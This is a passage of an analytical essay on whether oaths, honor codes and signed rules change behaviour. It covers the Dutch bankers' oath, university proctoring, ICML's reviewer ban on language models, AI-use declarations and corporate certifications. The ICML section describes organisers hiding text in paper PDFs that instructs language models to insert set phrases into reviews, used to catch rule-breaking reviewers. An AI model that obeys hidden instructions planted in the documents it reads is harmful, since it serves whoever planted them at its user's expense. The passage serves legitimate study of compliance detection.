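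There is much less evidence on whether the effect of an oath fades. In the tax game, the longest gap between the oath and the temptation was the time it took to sort some numbers. The advisers who always told the truth did so over several rounds in a single session. None of these results shows how much effect an oath still has after a month or a year, and professional oaths have to work over periods that long.

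### The Dutch bankers' oath

According to *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), the Netherlands was the first country to legally require an ethics oath in its financial sector. Senior executives and supervisory board members have had to swear it since 2013, and all employees in the sector since January 2015. Belgium adopted something similar in 2019.

Employees take and sign the oath at a ceremony their employer arranges. They promise to work ethically and carefully, and to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society while making "the customer's interests central". They also promise to follow the laws and codes that apply to them, keep confidences, not abuse what they know, act openly and accountably, and try to maintain trust in the sector. They can end with "So help me God" or a secular formula.

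An independent body, the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement, implements the system. Employees are personally accountable for breaches, and customers can complain about misconduct. In 2016, Dutch research found that two-thirds of the financial staff who swear the oath do not feel bound by it. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, responded by warning that people who broke the oath faced disciplinary proceedings and could end up looking for another job (DutchNews, *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister*, 2016).

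Judging by the tax game, the wording of the bankers' oath is weak, because "ethically and with care" is closer to the oaths that failed than to the ones that worked. A banking version of the most effective oath might have advisers promise, just before each meeting, not to recommend a loan to a customer who has enough savings. However, bankers swear their oath at a formal ceremony and can be disciplined for breaking it, while the online oaths had neither feature.

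The oath is also not universally known. Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 people living in the Netherlands for their 2023 paper, and almost half either did not know that the oath existed or thought it unlikely. Only about 18% said that bankers can be trusted, compared with 69% for people in general. Respondents who knew of the oath tended to trust bankers more, but this may be because people who already trust banks pay more attention to them.

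### Undercover customers

Weitzel and Kirchler tested whether the oath affects the advice customers receive by sending 51 professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks between August 2019 and March 2020. The auditors said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and were thinking of borrowing the money, but also mentioned having €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it. An independent Dutch budgeting institute recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, which left €8,200, enough to buy the car without a loan. Dutch rules have banned commission on loans since 2013, but selling loans could still help advisers meet performance targets and get promoted.

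The researchers randomly assigned the branches to three groups of 67. In one group the auditors only presented the problem. In another they began by saying they had heard that every bank employee takes an oath, and asked what it was for. In the third they complained that their own bank cared more about profit than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. After each visit the auditor rated how strongly the adviser had recommended borrowing and, separately, using savings.

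| What the auditor raised first | Advisers who favoured the loan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Clients' interests | 35.8% |
| The oath | 29.9% |

Mentioning the oath reduced loan-pushing by 16.4 percentage points, a statistically significant fall. The fall after the question about clients' interests was not significant, and Weitzel and Kirchler suggest that the oath does more than remind advisers to think of the customer. I don't think the data can support that conclusion, because the difference between the two groups is 24 advisers against 20, which could easily be chance. By the usual formula, even the 16.4-point effect has a confidence interval from roughly zero to 33 points, so its size is very uncertain.

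A larger problem is that every adviser in the study had already sworn the oath. The experiment measures what happens when a customer mentions it, and doesn't directly test how advisers would behave if the oath did not exist. Nearly half of the advisers who got no reminder favoured the loan, despite having promised to put the customer first. Kingsuwankul and colleagues suggest that the reminder may have worked because advisers had forgotten what they swore, or because a customer who mentions the oath seems more likely to complain, which could lead to discipline. Either way, the benefit depends on customers knowing about the oath and thinking to mention it.

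Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 policy experts, from bodies such as the Dutch central bank and the finance ministry, and 502 members of the working public to predict the results before they were known. The experts overestimated the effect of the oath reminder, and wrongly expected the question about clients' interests to work as well. The public's predictions were more accurate overall.

The bankers' oath covers everyone in the sector, so there are no unsworn Dutch bankers to compare with. A Dutch integrity pledge for people with a professional accounting degree does allow a comparison. Kingsuwankul and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Heese and others, which compared companies whose finance chiefs had taken this pledge with companies whose finance chiefs were not covered by it. After the pledge came in, the first group made less use of discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that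 managers can use to flatter their profits. Finance chiefs with an accounting degree may differ from the others in ways that also affect their accounts. But if the effect is real, it lasted far longer than any measured in the laboratory studies, because company accounts cover months of decisions.

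## University honor codes

American colleges have used honor codes for more than 200 years, according to *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes* by Merhar, Fash and Kuncel. The codes began as a way for students to defend their reputations and only later became a means of preventing cheating. Students under an honor code sign many times over several years, whereas the volunteers in most oath experiments swore once and made their choices in the same session. Honor codes also include several other rules, so the effect of signing is hard to isolate.

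### What a student agrees to

A traditional honor code has four main parts, according to BestColleges' *College Honor Codes Evolve to Meet the Times*. Students sign a pledge when they hand in work, must report classmates who cheat, take exams without a supervisor in the room, and largely run the disciplinary hearings. Even one violation may lead to permanent expulsion.

Princeton University's code, which dates from 1893, had all four parts until this year. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), a proposal that two Princeton deans put to the faculty, describes how it worked. On every exam paper, students wrote out and signed "I pledge my honor that I have not violated the Honor Code". Despite the word "pledge", this is an attestation. Students also had to report suspected cheating to an Honor Committee run by other students. The faculty took this duty to mean that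 proctors (staff who supervise an exam) were unnecessary, and its rules banned them.

If students under an honor code cheat less, the reason could be the signed pledge, the fear that a classmate will report them, the severity of the penalty, or the belief that nobody else is cheating.

According to Santa Clara University's *Do Honor Codes Work?*, the University of Maryland developed the modified honor code, which many other colleges copied. It keeps student leadership but puts more weight on education. Penalties are serious, but expulsion is not automatic. A student caught cheating receives an XF, a failing grade marked on the transcript as due to dishonesty, and can have the X removed by taking a seminar on academic integrity.

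### What the surveys found

Most of the evidence for honor codes comes from Donald McCabe, a professor at Rutgers University, and his co-author Linda Treviño, who both attended colleges with codes. From the early 1990s, they surveyed students at dozens of campuses, following up a 1964 finding that students at colleges with codes cheated less. In figures that McCabe published with Gary Pavela, a supporter of modified codes, 23% of students at colleges with traditional codes admitted serious cheating on a test or exam in the past year, compared with 45% at colleges with no code. Colleges with modified codes fell in between.

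The gap is large, and McCabe and Treviño found the same pattern more than once. But colleges with traditional codes differ from other colleges in many ways. Single-sex colleges and military academies often have them, while modified codes have spread mainly on larger campuses, so comparing colleges by type of code partly means comparing them by size and character. Applicants also choose where to study, and someone who dislikes the idea of reporting friends may well avoid a college that expects it. Barnard-Brak, Schmidt and Wei (2013) noted that earlier research on codes was correlational and so could not show cause and effect.

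The surveys also rely on students to report their own cheating. A code that teaches students to be ashamed of cheating may make them less willing to admit it, even anonymously. Suppose that 45% of students cheat at colleges with and without codes, and that every cheater at a college without a code admits it. If about half the cheaters at colleges with codes deny it, a survey there will find that about 23% cheat, and the whole gap will come from the denials. There is no evidence that denials are nearly this common, but the surveys cannot rule it out.

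Following one university over time deals with part of the selection problem. Duke adopted its code later than most of the colleges it compared itself with. The Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University* (2018) reports two rounds of McCabe's survey there, in 2000 and 2005. Students admitted less cheating in the second round, and their answers had moved closer to those at other colleges with codes. They still reported seeing more cheating than students at those colleges did, and more of them admitted falsifying laboratory data. This is better evidence than a comparison of different colleges, but it still depends on self-reports. Universities that introduce a code also tend to run discussions and training, and McCabe and Treviño suggested that these might explain much of the improvement.

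The same research suggests that a code matters less than what students believe about each other. *Cheating in academic institutions*, a review of ten years of studies, concludes that students' perceptions of their peers' behaviour are among the most powerful influences on cheating. A later book by McCabe and Treviño with Kenneth Butterfield, quoted in Ethical Systems' *Cheating in College*, says that peer influence is more strongly related to integrity than the presence of a code is. In The Observer's *Research examines cheating* (2005), McCabe said that a code does no good unless somebody explains its importance to students, and that students notice when staff ignore cheating. About 80% of the faculty he surveyed had seen or suspected cheating, but 57% had never reported any.

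Holly Tatum, a psychologist at Randolph College in Virginia, reviewed thirty years of research on honor codes and concluded that they are effective. She is more confident in this than the study designs seem to justify. She attributes the effect to education, social norms, reminders and clear policies, so even on her account the signature is a small part of the system.

### Testing the signature by itself

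A university can't easily apply an honor code to a random half of its students, but it can randomly choose which of them sign a statement before an exam. Corrigan-Gibbs, Cutrell and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, ran an experiment of this kind in a free online algorithms course for engineering students in India. Students took the final exam unsupervised to earn a certificate. One group received no extra instructions. Another read a short honor code and typed out a promise. A third read a warning that anyone caught cheating might have their exam cancelled, lose their account and be reported to their college, then typed a sentence acknowledging it.

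The researchers detected cheating directly. They searched the web for odd phrases from the students' answers to the one written question, and compared the answers without knowing which group each student was in. They also put the exam questions on a decoy website, with a button that supposedly revealed the answers but didn't. Searching for the exact text of a question brought up this site first, and a cookie from the exam platform identified students who visited it.

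| Group | Students | What they typed | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 125 | Nothing | 34.4% |
| Honor code | 137 | A promise not to use other websites or get help | 25.5% |
| Warning | 142 | That they understood the consequences of doing so | 15.5% |

The warning cut cheating by more than half, a statistically significant effect. The promise's effect was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real one. The 95% confidence interval, by the usual formula, runs from a 2-point increase in cheating to a 20-point fall. Reliably detecting a 9-point fall from this starting level would take about 430 students in each group by the 16/*d*² rule, three times the actual number. The difference between the promise and the warning was borderline, and it was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

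*Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2015), a larger follow-up, strengthens the evidence that the warning works better than the promise. It added a second exam, bringing the total to 632 students, and an experiment with 2,378 online workers in India and the United States. The warning roughly halved cheating in every setting. The promise reduced cheating slightly in both experiments, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

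Other experiments are no kinder to the signature:

- Frank LoSchiavo and Mark Shatz, psychologists at Ohio University, reported in 2011 that an honor code had no detectable effect on cheating in an online course, as measured by students' own reports. LoSchiavo told Inside Higher Ed that codes work better where people have strong social connections, and that students who feel distant find it easier to excuse themselves. The sample was narrow.
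- *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* describes a randomised experiment in which students who acknowledged an honesty statement scored about the same on an exam as students who did not. Scores are a doubtful measure of cheating, though. In the Indian course the cheaters averaged 30% and the others 40%, and none of the copied written answers was correct. Two students handed in a passage about cowbirds, because an ornithology paper was the top search result for "risky edges", a phrase in the question.
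- Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019), in *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?*, found that signing made things worse. They compared the multiple-choice answers of students who sat next to each other with those of pairs who did not, since neighbours who copy will have unusually similar answers. Students copied more after signing a no-cheating declaration, especially the weaker ones. The researchers suggest that the request weakened the norm against cheating and provoked some students to resist it.

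A 2023 study by Zhao and others found that reminders about academic integrity help, according to the bemusings blog post *Honor codes work...when students are reminded of them*.

These results are in tension with the 21-oath experiment, in which the best wordings named the exact behaviour. The Indian promise did too, and its estimated effect, though uncertain, was not much smaller than the best oath's. A modest benefit from a specific promise would fit both studies, but not the German-style declaration that backfired, and no existing evidence explains that difference well.

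### Why the warning did better

Students in both the promise group and the warning group typed out a sentence repeating the rule, so the act of signing can't explain the gap between the groups. The warning also listed penalties.

A promise works on people who would feel bad about breaking it. A warning also works on people who would cheat without guilt but don't want to get caught. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suspect that few people feel bad about breaking a promise made to a website. They cite a review of 63 studies that concluded that some people always cheat, some never do, and the rest respond to things such as monitoring and their own discomfort with lying.

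The warning's effect depended on students believing it. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues chose penalties they could realistically impose, but they took no action against the cheaters they found. They note that students who sat many exams and saw nobody punished might stop taking the threat seriously. They also worry that a warning could put off honest students.

A traditional honor code asks students to promise not to cheat, and threatens those who do with a hearing and perhaps expulsion. But with no proctor in the room, the threat's effectiveness depends on how willing other students are to report cheating.

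### Reporting had collapsed before AI arrived

At Stanford, where students wrote an honor code in 1921, students had almost stopped reporting each other by 2018–19. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026) reports 136 violations that year, two of them reported by students, and 393 in 2020–21, during the pandemic, none of them reported by students. Both years came before the release of ChatGPT. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who worked on the reforms, said the system depended on students reporting each other and "had been broken here for a long time".

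Princeton's figures are similar. *Princeton Introduces Proctoring, Changing Century-Old Honor Code*, an article republished by AACRAO, an association of university registrars, describes the student newspaper's 2025 survey of 501 graduating seniors. About 45% had known of a violation and not reported it, while 0.4%, or about two people, had made a report. Roughly one in a hundred seniors who knew of a violation had therefore reported one.

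Generative AI then made cheating easier and harder to notice. A student with a small device can get an answer in seconds, and Jarrett and Gordin argue that other students are much less likely to notice this than older forms of cheating. They add that students who feared being exposed and shamed on social media had turned to anonymous reports, which the Honor Committee struggled to follow up. Many teachers had also replaced take-home exams with in-class exams, partly because of AI, so more grades depended on exams taken in unsupervised rooms. In the survey of seniors, 28% said they had used ChatGPT on an assignment that prohibited it, more than double the previous year's share.

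### The return of the proctor

Princeton's faculty voted on 11 May 2026 to have staff supervise all in-class exams from 1 July. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports only one vote against. Princeton kept the signed statement, the duty to report and the student-run hearings. Proctors don't intervene during exams, but they report suspected cheating to the Honor Committee and can testify there.

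Stanford's change took longer and met more opposition. Instructors there had long promised not to take "unusual or unreasonable precautions" against cheating, which ruled out proctors. In 2023 the Faculty Senate voted 21–12 to allow proctoring after the undergraduate senate had rejected it. One vice provost called this the "nuclear option", according to The Stanford Daily's *The Faculty Senate’s motion to permit proctoring next academic year, explained*. Many students feared that proctoring would make the campus more hostile and that proctors would watch Black and brown students more closely. The university ran a pilot instead, starting in 2024. By April 2026 the student bodies had agreed to proctoring, and the Faculty Senate approved it unanimously. Instructors may use proctors from 1 September 2026 but don't have to, according to Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring*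 (2026).

Not everyone has followed. Middlebury College in Vermont, whose economics department has proctored exams since 2014, rejected a college-wide proposal last December.

Neither Princeton nor Stanford based its decision on a measured fall in cheating. Jarrett and Gordin cite a widespread "perception" of cheating and a belief that proctors would deter it. Stanford University's *Charge to the Academic Integrity Working Group* asked the group to assess whether proctoring could reduce cheating. But *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), the university's account of the April vote, mentions only favourable feedback from instructors and students. One of the group's leaders said that the old system put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to cheat to keep up or else report their peers. That is a good reason for the change even if proctors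 catch few people, as may well happen in a lecture hall of 600.

It will be difficult to tell from official records whether proctoring works. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) appeared this September, just as proctors returned. Proctors could lower the number of cases by deterring cheating or raise it by noticing more. At Stanford, instructors who already suspect cheating are probably the most likely to choose a proctor, which would bias any comparison between supervised and unsupervised courses.

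### What defenders of unproctored exams say

Opposition to proctoring at Princeton was larger than the faculty vote suggests. In a survey of 806 students, 50.1% favoured proctoring and 44.9% opposed it. Opponents argued that students should behave honorably and that the 1893 agreement obliged students and teachers to trust each other. Frank Strasburger wrote in The Daily Princetonian (*Can honor survive the 21st century?*, 2026) that the main issue was what kind of community students were willing to live in, rather than where or how they took exams.

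Several alumni wrote to the magazine that published Bonette's article. James Wright, class of 1958, remembered a small surge of pride each time he signed. Randy Evans, class of 1969, said proctoring implied that students were expected to cheat and then perjure themselves, and suggested designing some exams to allow internet use. Murphy Sewall, class of 1964, blamed stress and thought better assessments would do more than proctors.

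Better-designed exams could remove some of the temptation to cheat, with or without a proctor. The argument from trust is harder to answer with data, because a person can value unsupervised exams even if they allow more cheating. But that argument depends on the trust existing, and honest students have reason to doubt that it does when almost half of a graduating class has known of a violation and not reported it. Randolph College, which still has an honor code, lets students take their tests in a proctored room. Tatum, who teaches there, says that many like to do so because nobody can then accuse them of cheating.

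## Signed rules on using AI: reviewers, authors and employees

Princeton brought proctors back partly because generative AI had made cheating harder to notice. Researchers face a similar temptation to misuse AI when they write or review papers, as do employees with deadlines. Journals, conferences and employers have mostly responded with written rules that people agree to follow or sign to confirm they have followed. The best evidence on such rules comes from a machine-learning conference whose organisers checked compliance and randomly assigned some reviewers their rule.

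### Reviewers under a ban

In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For its 2026 meeting, which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers, it wrote two rules. The stricter one banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The looser one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

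Reviewers said in advance which rule they preferred, or that either would do, and authors could require the ban for their own papers. The organisers then assigned each reviewer one rule and displayed it beside every paper. ICML also required reviewers to attest on each main-track review form that they had "strictly followed" their rule and understood that breaking it could get their own papers rejected.

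To check compliance, the organisers added text to each paper's PDF that was invisible to human readers but instructed language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. When both appeared, someone read the review to rule out innocent explanations, such as the reviewer noticing the instruction and mentioning it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

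Hidden marks flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, so 1.5% were flagged. About 63% of reviewers, or some 11,000 people, worked under the ban, so the marks caught 4% to 5% of them.

ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers because the marks had turned up in more than half of their reviews. Each paper must have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and the organisers rejected the paper if that author had broken the ban. They rejected 497 papers, for which 398 of the offenders were the nominated reviewers, so innocent co-authors lost their papers too. The other 108 offenders had no paper at stake in this way. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allowed the organisers to reject every paper that an offender had co-authored, so the penalty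 was milder than the threat. They announced the penalty six days after the deadline for reviews, too late to deter anyone that year.

### What the count missed

The 506 offenders are a minimum. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so correcting for cases where models did not follow it would raise the number of flagged reviews only from 795 to about 1,000. More offenders probably escaped detection because of how they used the tools. The phrases will not end up in the review if a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a proof, has it polish a draft without uploading the paper, or rewrites its text. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period.

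In July, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of reviewers whom the organisers had not already caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. If these respondents were typical of reviewers who were not caught, about a quarter of all reviewers under the ban broke it, and the hidden marks caught roughly one in six of those who did. Prize-winning reviewers were over-represented in the survey, but correcting for this barely changed the figure. Nearly all of those who admitted a breach must also have signed a statement that they had complied, because the main review form required it.

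Reviewers under the looser rule did no better. Of the 425 who answered, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, such as asking a model for questions to raise or for the paper's weaknesses. ICML had listed the prohibited uses, much as the most effective honesty oath named the exact behaviour. But the list left out some uses, such as checking a paper's technical correctness, which many reviewers used models to do. Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

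### What the lottery showed

But the ban did change behaviour. The organisers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had agreed to follow either rule, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the looser rule. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It classed 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the looser rule. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points for this 12.8-point gap.

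Comparing reviewers who chose their own rule gives a much larger gap. The table shows Pangram's results for a wider sample of reviews.

| What reviewers said they wanted | Rule they worked under | Reviews classed as human-written |
|---|---|---|
| The ban | The ban | 59.0% |
| Either rule | The ban | 47.4% |
| Either rule | The looser rule | 37.0% |
| The looser rule | The looser rule | 29.0% |

Reviewers who chose the ban were 30 points ahead of those who chose the looser rule. Based on the lottery, the ban itself had an effect of about 13 points, so more than half of the gap probably reflects differences between the reviewers who chose each rule. Without the lottery, ICML could easily have attributed the whole gap to the ban.

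The experiment compared a ban, backed by a threat and some checking, with a more permissive rule. Both groups signed the same statement of compliance, so the experiment doesn't show what signing added. Among reviewers who did not use AI and explained why, 61.7% cited the rules, but they might have obeyed an unsigned rule too.

Pangram also classed about half of the reviews under the ban as wholly or partly AI-written, more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted using AI. Detector errors and the grammar checkers that ICML allowed may explain some of the gap. Under-reporting probably explains much of it, even though the survey was anonymous.

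None of this had much effect on which papers ICML accepted. In a separate lottery, the organisers chose 10% of the papers whose authors allowed either rule and assigned them only to reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were nearly identical. Authors may still want a human reader even if the decision is the same, and those who insisted on the ban often did not get one.

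The effect of a ban is much harder to judge without random assignment. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned reviewers for its journals from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found that the number of reviews with AI-written text fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter of the ban, then began rising again. They describe the fall as more than 50%, but their counts give 26%, and a fall of that size from such small numbers could easily be chance. By 2024, 4.8% of reviews contained AI-written text.

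### Authors who declare their use of AI

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals and estimated the amount of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a rule on AI, and all but 29 of those allowed authors to use AI if they declared it. AI-written text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a rule.

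Rules that permit AI and ask for a declaration aren't designed to slow its use, so the number of declarations is a better test of them than He and Bu's correct conclusion that they have not slowed it. The rules look worse on that test. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, declared AI use. They estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that declared it. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a rule, but roughly the same share of journals have one, so there is little sign that the rules prompted the declarations.

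These figures probably overstate the failure somewhat. The search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission system. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its rule, and some rules may have been too new to affect published papers. Declarations also became more common, rising from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

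Evanko and Di Natale found AI-written text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to AACR journals in 2024. According to a Nature report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the AACR requires it.

Asking every author directly about AI use doesn't seem to solve under-reporting. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required authors to answer questions about it since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 submissions, and that the share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. The study did not run an AI detector on the submissions, but medical authors in general are unlikely to use AI so much less than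 cancer researchers do.

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements about AI use in 40% of the papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. ICLR had threatened to reject papers that did not disclose extensive AI use, and it made a section on AI use compulsory for its 2027 meeting. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of these sections and found none in which researchers said they had used no AI.

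The penalty and the compulsory section may both have helped, but computer scientists also use these tools more openly than most researchers, and most of the journal data predates these conferences. The available figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

A declaration can also be too vague to tell a reader much. Leysen and colleagues point out that using AI to "assist with writing this paper" could mean fixing the grammar or doing part of the research. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought it most important to declare AI's role in designing research and less important to declare its use in editing. In practice, authors most often declared using AI to polish text and edit code.

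### How far to trust a detector

Comparisons of declared and detected AI use depend on the detector's accuracy. The AACR's tool wrongly found AI-written text in 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) submitted before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 26 of the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024, but it flagged 2,749. Detector error therefore explains very little of the gap between declared and detected use at these journals, unless people's own writing has since become much more like a chatbot's.

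However, the tool could not distinguish text composed by AI from text translated or edited by AI. So if a journal exempts light editing, an author can use AI, trigger the detector and still have nothing to declare. A critic whom Bradford quotes in The Scientist wants publishers to drop such exemptions because nobody knows where light editing ends.

The error rate also matters more when an editor has to decide about one person. If a journal receives 10,000 honest manuscripts, a 0.22% error rate means about 22 false accusations. Saha and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often classed human reviews polished by AI as AI-written. That is a serious problem under a rule that permits polishing, and one reason ICML used hidden phrases to decide on penalties. The hidden phrases gave almost no false alarms but missed most offenders.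 Pangram probably missed fewer, but it would have been a poor basis for punishing anyone. *Disclosure is not documentation* summarises guidance that editors should not rely on detectors alone in misconduct cases.

### Whether declaring has a cost

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. The evidence on human readers, summarised by Leysen and colleagues, is mixed. People who disclose AI use are trusted less in some experiments, and readers discount AI-written text more than AI-edited text. But when machine-learning experts rated versions of an abstract, those who knew which versions AI had written or edited rated every version higher than those who had to guess. No study seems to have tested whether a declaration alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

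Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers instead, since conferences have begun to use them. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI systems rate the versions. Declaring AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference to the ratings. All six systems gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it described AI as a research agent that ran the experiments and drafted the text.

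The penalty could matter for papers near the borderline. In one simulation, a single AI reviewer made every decision, and only one paper at a time carried a declaration that a research agent had been used. Among previously accepted papers, the significant penalties raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points above the rate from a second reading alone. Real conferences use several reviewers and a human chair, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

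For ordinary writing help, then, fear of a penalty from AI reviewers looks exaggerated. Authors who relied heavily on AI have more reason to worry, and editors most need their declarations. If declaring AI use lowers their chances of acceptance and staying silent carries little risk of detection, the rule favours less honest authors. A compulsory declaration section might reduce the penalty by making declarations normal, but a dishonest author can still write that AI only polished the text.

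### Employees and the annual sign-off

Evidence from workplaces is much thinner. The largest survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, had 48,340 respondents. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and over half reported hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own work. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of a science organisation where staff preferred a commercial AI tool to the approved internal ones and disagreed about what the rules required.

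The survey suggests that breaches are common, but it doesn't show whether signing a policy prevents them. Its figures are self-reported, and employees who don't know their employer's rules can't say accurately whether they broke them. ICML's survey of reviewers is newer and in one way more informative, because each reviewer had an explicit rule. But unlike employees, reviewers are mostly unpaid, often work on their own computers, and have no manager watching them.

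Most employers who want a signature collect it once a year, through a form where the employee scrolls through the policy and ticks a box. This gives the employer a dated record that the employee accepted that version of the policy, which helps in a disciplinary case. The record doesn't show whether the employee read, understood or followed the policy, so even a 100% completion rate shows only that the compliance department got everyone to sign.

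An annual form also has to affect behaviour for a whole year. About two months after ICML's reviewing ended, 124 of the 1,281 reviewers who were asked and answered, almost a tenth, said they were unsure which rule they had worked under. Some may have remembered but preferred not to say. Employees who tick a box once a year get much less help remembering their rule than these reviewers, who saw theirs beside every paper they reviewed.

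Information security departments have collected policy acknowledgements for decades, but no sound experiment seems to have isolated their effect on what employees do. Research on security policies relies heavily on questionnaires about whether employees intend to comply, and intentions are a poor substitute for conduct. Employers also tend to introduce a policy to everyone on the same day, which leaves nobody to compare the signers with. The nearest evidence is from honesty oaths and online exams, where specific promises sometimes helped and a warning of penalties helped more. That evidence is of little use for judging the effect of a form signed many months earlier.

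### What a workplace could measure

An employer could get better evidence with little extra effort by introducing the sign-off in stages. Suppose a firm has 2,400 employees in 40 equal teams and wants to stop them from putting company documents into unapproved chatbots. It sends everyone the rules and the same training on the same day, then picks ten teams at random to sign each month from January to April. Because the teams differ only by chance and in whether they have signed, any difference in behaviour larger than chance would explain comes from the sign-off.

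The firm also needs to measure behaviour before anyone signs. Suppose its network logs show that 30% of staff in every team used unapproved chatbots in December. By the end of February, half of the teams have signed, and the share in those teams is 21%. In the other teams it has fallen to 27%, perhaps because the firm has launched an approved assistant. The share fell by 9 points among those who signed and by 3 points among those who didn't, so the effect of signing is 6 points.

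By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting a 6-point effect from this starting level takes about 930 people in each group, and the February comparison has 1,200. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 3,700. The real numbers are higher because people in the same team pick up each other's habits. A small firm could therefore detect only a large effect, but several firms using the same form could pool their results.

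Network logs don't record what employees do on personal phones. A sign-off might therefore appear to work because it pushed people onto their own devices, which would be worse for the firm's data. An anonymous survey before and after each stage would help to detect this, although the ICML results suggest that it would understate actual use. Some ICML reviewers proposed that conferences provide an approved model and log how people use it. An employer could do this more easily than a conference, and employees would then have less reason to use other AI tools.

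The firm could also test the content of the form. Some teams, again chosen by lot, could sign a general promise to use AI responsibly, and others a specific promise not to paste client documents into outside tools. A third group could sign the specific promise and receive a notice about the firm's log checks and the consequences of breaking the rule. A fourth could receive only the notice. This would need far more people than the simple test, but it would separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the warning.

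To find out how long the effect lasts, the firm would have to delay the last teams' signatures by much more than a month. Once every team has signed, there are no unsigned teams left for comparison, so the firm couldn't tell whether use rose the following autumn because the promise's effect had worn off or because chatbots had improved.

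## Signatures with legal penalties: company accounts and government suppliers

An employee who breaks a signed AI policy usually risks nothing worse than losing their job. American law attaches much heavier penalties to two other kinds of signed attestation. Executives can go to prison for certifying company accounts they know are false, and suppliers that misstate their computer security to the government can be sued for fraud.

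### What executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Two of its sections require the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign statements certifying the company's accounts.

For each annual and quarterly report, Section 302 requires the two executives to state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud before the company publishes its figures, such as having different people approve and record a payment. They confirm that they have evaluated these controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses.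 The section has no criminal penalty of its own, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can sue over a false certification.

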